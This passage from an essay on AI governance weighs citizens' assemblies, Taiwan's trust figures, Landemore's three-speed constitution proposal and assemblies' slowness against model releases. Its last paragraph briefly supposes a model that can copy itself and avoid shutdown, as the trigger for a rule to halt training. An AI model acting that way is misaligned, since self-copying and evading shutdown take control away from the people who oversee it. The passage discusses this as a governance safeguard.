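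A permanent assembly with rotating members would partly solve this. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the UK government create one on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day event with 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The organisers called it a "stakeholder assembly", which differs from a group chosen by lottery. Oliver Escobar, who designed the event, is a professor of democratic innovation, so it could be expected to favour a proposal of this kind.

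Supporters also expect participation to increase trust in government. Rose cites Tang's claim that Taiwan's reforms helped raise trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a new president in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the 61-point rise came from public participation.

### Keeping up with AI

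Assemblies are slow. The German project described earlier takes 14 months, and in Ireland six months passed between the committee's first and second calls for an assembly without any decision to hold one. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time, so the systems that members study might be obsolete by the time they make their recommendations.

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may be a way to slow decisions down enough to make them legitimate and safe. This argument is persuasive when the people deciding can also make the companies wait. If companies keep training models while an assembly meets, its decision will simply come late.

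Landemore instead proposes working at three speeds. AI models would first consult people around the world and produce a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems facilitating. Finally, national assemblies and a global one would confirm, change or replace it. If time ran out before the later stages were finished, there would at least be a first draft.

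The fastest stage is also the most exposed to bias. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 leading AI models with people surveyed in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. The first draft would also leave out people who don't use the platforms. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. A mistake in a document about AI might be harder to correct if companies had already made irreversible decisions based on it.

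Some of an assembly's work goes out of date more slowly than the technology. People's views on whether a faster cure for cancer is worth a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe probably won't change with each new model, although their beliefs about whether a given model carries that risk should change with the evidence. A standing assembly could therefore set conditional rules, such as requiring training to stop if independent tests find that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Evaluators could apply the rule on the day they got the test results, and the members could meet twice a year to hear whether the tests still measured the right thing.
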